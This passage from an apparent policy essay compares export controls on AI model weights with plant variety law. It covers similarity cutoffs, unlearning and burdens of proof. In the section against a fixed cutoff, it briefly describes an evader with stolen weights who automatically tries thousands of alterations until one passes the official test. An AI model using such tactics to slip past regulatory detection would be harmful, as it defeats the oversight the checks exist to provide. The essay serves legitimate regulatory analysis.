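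**Removing the dangerous capability** from a model removes the reason for controlling it, but almost every weight test would still flag the model. The English judge read the plant rule as excluding Tang Gold because it had lost two essential characteristics of Nadorcott. The same reading would exclude this model from control. That seems right here, provided that the law specifies which characteristics count, so that a model that has only lost its safeguards is not excluded too.

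But the inspector has to find out whether the capability is gone or only hidden, and passing one test isn't enough to show that. A reasonable check would be to try to restore the skill with a modest, specified amount of further training. Mukherjee and Chang accept verified unlearning as a defence in copyright cases and want independent audits of how the model performs. Release is also hard to reverse. According to UPOV's notes, a variety's essential characteristics "may evolve over time". The list of capabilities that a government considers dangerous may change too, and by then the weights may be on thousands of computers.

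### Where the analogy with plants fails

Plant variety law encourages breeders to use one another's varieties. At a seminar on essentially derived varieties, Peter Button, the Vice Secretary-General of UPOV, called the breeder's exemption a cornerstone of the convention because it gives breeders access to the best plant material. Weight controls are meant to deny some people access to the best models, so the two systems set their cutoffs for opposite reasons. Breeders need a cutoff so that they can build on a rival's work and know when they owe something for it. Many of their disputes can end with a licence and a share of the revenue, but a regulator who discovers a smuggled model can't solve the problem by collecting a royalty.

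The cost of mistakes differs accordingly. Let *p* be the probability that a model is a derivative, *F* the cost of wrongly treating an independent model as one, and *L* the loss from missing a real one. Acting against the model is worthwhile when the expected loss from doing nothing is the greater, that is, when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *L*)

If both mistakes are equally harmful, the regulator should act when derivation is more likely than not. If missing a derivative is 99 times as harmful, it should act when the probability of derivation reaches 1%. When a plant derivative is missed, the owner of the original variety loses sales, which a court can later compensate, but developers lose control of weights once someone has published them, as Khawam notes. The regulator is therefore justified in demanding records on weaker evidence than a plant court would require, but not in deleting a model or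 prosecuting its developer on that evidence, because *F* is much higher for those actions.

The plant rule also extends an existing property right. McCabe (2026), in *Shadow Derivatives*, argues that model weights fall outside copyright's rules on derivative works because they are functional rather than expressive. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) suggests that copyright may not protect weights because the training process, rather than a human author, determines their values. The owner of a plant variety looks for derived varieties, but the government has to detect models derived from controlled weights. The developer may help, but a company that has lost its weights could prefer not to disclose it.

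Location also makes enforcement harder for the regulator than for the owner of a plant variety right. A plant variety right applies only in the territory of the state that granted it, and the owner sues sellers there. An export control deals with copies that have left the country, where the country's own inspectors have the least power.

A breeder who suspects that a rival's lettuce was derived from their own variety can usually buy the seed and have a laboratory test it. Maize is an exception because its inbred lines are kept private. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, notes that the leading American developers have traditionally kept their weights private and sold access to models on their own servers. An inspector who can only send questions to a suspect model must rely on output tests, whose error rates were much higher. The Korean dispute was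 quick partly because both companies had published their weights, so anyone could repeat the comparison. A regulator could arrange a private comparison by having both parties bring their weights to a secure facility that releases only the score. That requires the suspect's cooperation, and the regulator would have to verify that the weights supplied were the ones in use.

Cooperation is least likely when the suspect is a state. A court can reasonably rule against a company that refuses to produce its records, because an innocent company would normally want to clear its name. Suppose, using invented figures, that 5% of innocent companies and 60% of guilty ones would refuse. A refusal would multiply the odds of guilt by 12. A government laboratory has legitimate military and commercial secrets to protect, so perhaps 80% of innocent laboratories and all guilty ones would refuse. A refusal would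 then multiply the odds by only 1.25. If the burden of proof shifted to such laboratories, most findings against them would rest on their refusal rather than on evidence of copying. Two rival governments might instead agree in advance on what inspectors may see, for example early checkpoints but not the training data.

### The case for a fixed number in law

The best argument for writing a cutoff into law is that everyone can apply it beforehand. A developer could run the official software on a new model before releasing it, and a data centre could do the same before hosting it. The strongest weight tests are quick, and a small agency could run them without AI specialists. A numerical cutoff also applies equally to well-connected and unknown companies, which is harder to guarantee when a panel weighs all the circumstances.

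Waiting for courts to clarify a vague standard could take decades. Bird & Bird's *Plant Breeders' Rights*, citing the English High Court's judgment, reports that by 2026 courts worldwide had interpreted the rule on essentially derived varieties only a few times in the 35 years since its adoption. The American order of June 2026 lasted less than three weeks. An inquiry into training records and retained traits could not have settled a dispute about a derivative in that time, but a laboratory could have measured similarity in an afternoon.

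The best weight tests also leave a wide gap between related and unrelated models, an advantage that most crops lacked. A fixed cutoff is therefore quite defensible for deciding whether two sets of weights have a common origin.

### The case against it

A weight control, though, needs to establish more than common origin. In the table, a cutoff strict enough to catch the light fine-tune also catches the separate fine-tune of an open base and the version without the dangerous capability, but it misses the distilled student. Changing the cutoff cannot correct these errors, because the similarity score doesn't contain the information needed to correct them.

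A fixed cutoff would also give evaders a target, as it does in maize. Maize breeders need a growing season for each attempt, but someone with a stolen model and the official software could automatically try thousands of small alterations and keep one that passes.

A statutory cutoff also risks locking in a bad measure. A legislature that had acted on the first Korean analysis might have adopted a cutoff of 0.95 cosine similarity for LayerNorm weights, which would have put independently trained models under suspicion. Sionic AI could correct its analysis by publishing a new one, but amending a statute can take years. *Technological Change and the Design of Plant Variety Protection Regimes* warns that intellectual property systems written for a single industry can become obsolete as its technology changes. Breeding technology took decades to unsettle the 1991 definition, while researchers have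 published most of the weight tests described here since 2023.

When derivatives are rare, even an accurate test can produce a large share of false positives. Suppose an inspector screens 10,000 models, of which 20 are derivatives, with a test that catches all 20 and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. The test will flag about 30 models, and about ten of them will not be derivatives. Asking all 30 developers for their records would be a modest burden, but banning their models without further inquiry would be wrong in about a third of the cases.

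The objections to a numerical cutoff outweigh the case for it when the score decides the outcome, but not when the score only starts an inquiry. A legislature could keep most of the speed of a numerical test by letting a high score block a transfer for, say, 30 days while the developer produces its records. The statute would set out the questions and deadlines, and a technical annex would contain the measure, the reference models and the cutoff. The annex should also expire, perhaps after a year, unless the regulator has tested the cutoff on new models. Review would then not depend on someone remembering to do it, as the five-yearly maize reviews did.
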